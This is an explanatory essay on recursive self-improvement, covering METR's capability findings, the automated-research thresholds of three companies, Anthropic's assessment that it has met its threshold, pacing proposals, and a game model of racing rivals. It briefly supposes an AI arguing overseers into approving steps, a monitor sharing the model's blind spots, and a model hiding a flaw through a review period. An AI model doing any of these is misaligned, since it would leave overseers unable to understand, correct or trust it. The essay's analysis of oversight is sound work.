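AI does worse when choosing the task is part of the job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on AI research skills, added tasks that depend more on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was wise.

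An AI would also need computing power. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking an ordinary AI service to train a language model from scratch. The service did so after a single prompt, then tried out improvements when asked. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, as expected given how little computing power an ordinary user has. The experiment shows that AI can carry out the steps, but not that it can find the ideas that would make a successor better than itself.

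### Where routine development ends

If AI already does most of the coding, it is hard to say when ordinary development becomes recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US security policy non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell the two apart and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

It is sensible to ask about configurations because the same model could suggest code to an engineer in one team and run a training process unsupervised in another. Pu and colleagues' definition would draw the line where AI begins to revise the updater. By that standard, a model that writes 80 per cent of the code is doing routine work if people decide what the code is for and whether to use it. A model that wrote much less code but redesigned the tests for accepting its successors would be closer to recursion.

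Human approval can also become a formality. At an October 2026 event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Conitzer's working group considered a process in which AI does all the work and people only approve each step. People might stop understanding what they approve and continue because the AI argues that continuing is safe. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Judges may rarely overrule such a program even though they are familiar with bail decisions, and nobody would be familiar with the design of a superhuman AI.

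### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set levels of automated AI research at which they intend to take extra precautions. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

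| Threshold | Trigger | Measure | What should happen then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | A model could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers | At competitive cost | Closer monitoring, stronger security, alignment tests and reports open to outside review |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part | Two years' progress in one, compared with the rate before AI contributed much | The same |
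| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Researchers' work in 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
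| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates | Stronger security and an approved safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | At comparable total cost | Still stronger security and an approved safety case |

The thresholds differ most in how early they would apply. One of OpenAI's two triggers for its Critical level is progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" meant three, models would already have advanced by 15 months' worth of 2024 progress when the threshold was met. The other trigger, a superhuman research agent, could apply sooner if OpenAI recognised one. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold has no number, which leaves more to judgement.

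Anthropic's acceleration threshold has the advantage that it can apply before anyone has observed a doubling, because expecting one is enough. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said much of its evidence consists of lagging indicators, and that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which would exclude a single jump.

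### Whether Anthropic has crossed its line

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the full version of its report, which METR could read, Anthropic was less confident. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

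In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, writing in November about the more recent evidence, thought the threshold had been crossed.

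Anthropic then changed its assessment. In early November, it warned in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In another filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research.

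The filing didn't name the expected models or say how much faster they would make research. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A threshold based on expectations can give an earlier warning than one based on measurements, but it requires more trust in the company.

Better measurements might not have settled whether a doubling had occurred. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. A company that waited for clear evidence of a doubling could cross the threshold long before it found any. Under a more cautious rule, the company would act once a doubling was plausible, and METR thought one already was for July.

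### Evidence and safeguards instead of proof

None of these thresholds requires proof that a model is safe or that its successors will be. This is understandable, because verification tools can prove only narrow properties of small networks. The companies instead look for signs of danger and add protections when they find them. Google DeepMind's "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company's own governance body must accept.

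Anthropic's plans are the most relevant to self-improvement. The company plans to record critical development work and use AI to check for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to look inside its models and try to provoke bad behaviour from them. Anthropic gives a good reason for this in its filing, warning that as Claude does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility" into processes that people can no longer understand or control. But if Claude's judgement is flawed, an AI monitor based on the same model may miss the same faults, as the reviewers in Roesner and Kohno's experiment did.

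In May, an outside review by METR (2026) found weaknesses in an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the danger from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of too few staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

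The companies also write and revise these rules themselves. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework and issued four versions of it between April and July. Anthropic (2026) explained that one April version clarified the research threshold because readers had found the wording unclear. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if other companies don't.

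It is unclear what a complete set of conditions for starting recursive self-improvement would contain. Conitzer's working group tried to list them and filled a spreadsheet. Some were concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, but others were unsolved research problems, such as how to align far more advanced systems.

Conitzer thinks the participants were imagining three different outcomes. In the first, AI gets much better at digital work, such as hacking and proving theorems, but acts on the physical world only through existing links. In the second, it also builds and runs factories, but still reasons in terms people can follow. In the third, people can't understand what it is doing at all, so asking for their approval would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help most with the first outcome and might do little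 about the third.

Some people hope to avoid the problem by having AI do alignment research as well. Conitzer would welcome AI's help, but argues that if people hand over all of this research, building the system that does it becomes their last piece of alignment work. If they get it wrong, they may have no chance to fix it later. Fallenstein described the same difficulty for the first system in a long chain of successors.

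### Calls to slow down

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow development but did not ask for a pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under the proposed legislation, leading AI companies would have to assess the risks of their models, admit outside evaluators and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

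The waiting period is the proposal most closely aimed at recursion. It would let people study each new model before its work affected its successor. Faster research leaves less time to correct errors, and the wait would preserve some of that time. It wouldn't help if the model could hide a flaw for 90 days, or if people didn't know what to look for.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment and will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues.

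David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. The concern is reasonable because large companies can more easily afford costly tests. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and a rule that benefits the company proposing it may still reduce risk. A better way to judge the plan is by whether independent evaluators could see and publish enough to hold Anthropic to account. In METR's investigation, the evaluators could see a great deal but publish much less.

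Anthropic's six-week delay may gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the next model safer. But one company's delay is a poor substitute for an agreement if the aim is to give everyone else more time.

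### Whether to start when a rival might

Developers often defend going ahead by pointing to their rivals: if someone else will do it anyway, holding back achieves nothing. Conitzer tests this argument with a simple game. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other. Each project also causes expected damage *r* to both. The first developer's payoffs are:

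| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, starting adds 1 and costs *r*. A developer that cares only about its own payoff therefore starts if *r* is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than nothing once *r* is above one half. Conitzer works through three values:

| Risk, *r* | Payoff to each if both start | Best choice for each | Result |
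|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | Start | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | Start | Both start and both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 | Hold back | Neither starts |

The middle case is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each developer does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In the last case, starting is a mistake even for a completely selfish developer, so a rival's plans do not justify it.

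This version assumes that the risks add up, so two projects are twice as dangerous as one. Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which recursive self-improvement is either always disastrous or always harmless, and nobody knows which. A second project therefore adds no danger. With *r* at 3/2, a developer that starts gets −1/2 whatever its rival does. One that holds back gets −3/2 if the rival starts and 0 otherwise. Each developer's best choice is now to do whatever its rival does.

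Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well light some too, since the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Yet both would be better off in the dark, and neither would light a candle if living there alone. They might still light candles out of habit, if small candles had always been safe and the shops now sold only large ones. Conitzer suspects that AI companies are in a similar position, because everyone is used to everyone else pressing ahead.

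The argument about rivals is strongest in this version of the game, but it depends on how likely the rival is to start. With *r* at 3/2, holding back is better if that chance is below one in three. With *r* at 10, the limit rises to nine in ten. A developer can use its rival as a reason to start only if it is sure enough that the rival will start, and the more dangerous it believes the technology to be, the surer it has to be.

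Conitzer notes that the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second project adds half as much risk as the first. The developers then face a Prisoner's Dilemma if *r* is between two-thirds and 1, and the problem of the flammable house if *r* is between 1 and 2. Above 2, each should hold back whatever the other does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement to hold back needs penalties, because each developer gains by breaking it. In the flammable house, neither wants to start if the other won't, so it may be enough if each can check that the other is holding back.

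The game simplifies the situation of real developers, who have more than one rival, don't all face the same benefits and risks, and make many gradual decisions instead of pressing a single button. Conitzer notes that governments or companies could create a sharper decision by agreeing on a clear red line. The more serious problem is that nobody knows the value of *r*, and two developers who agreed on everything else could still disagree about which game they were playing.
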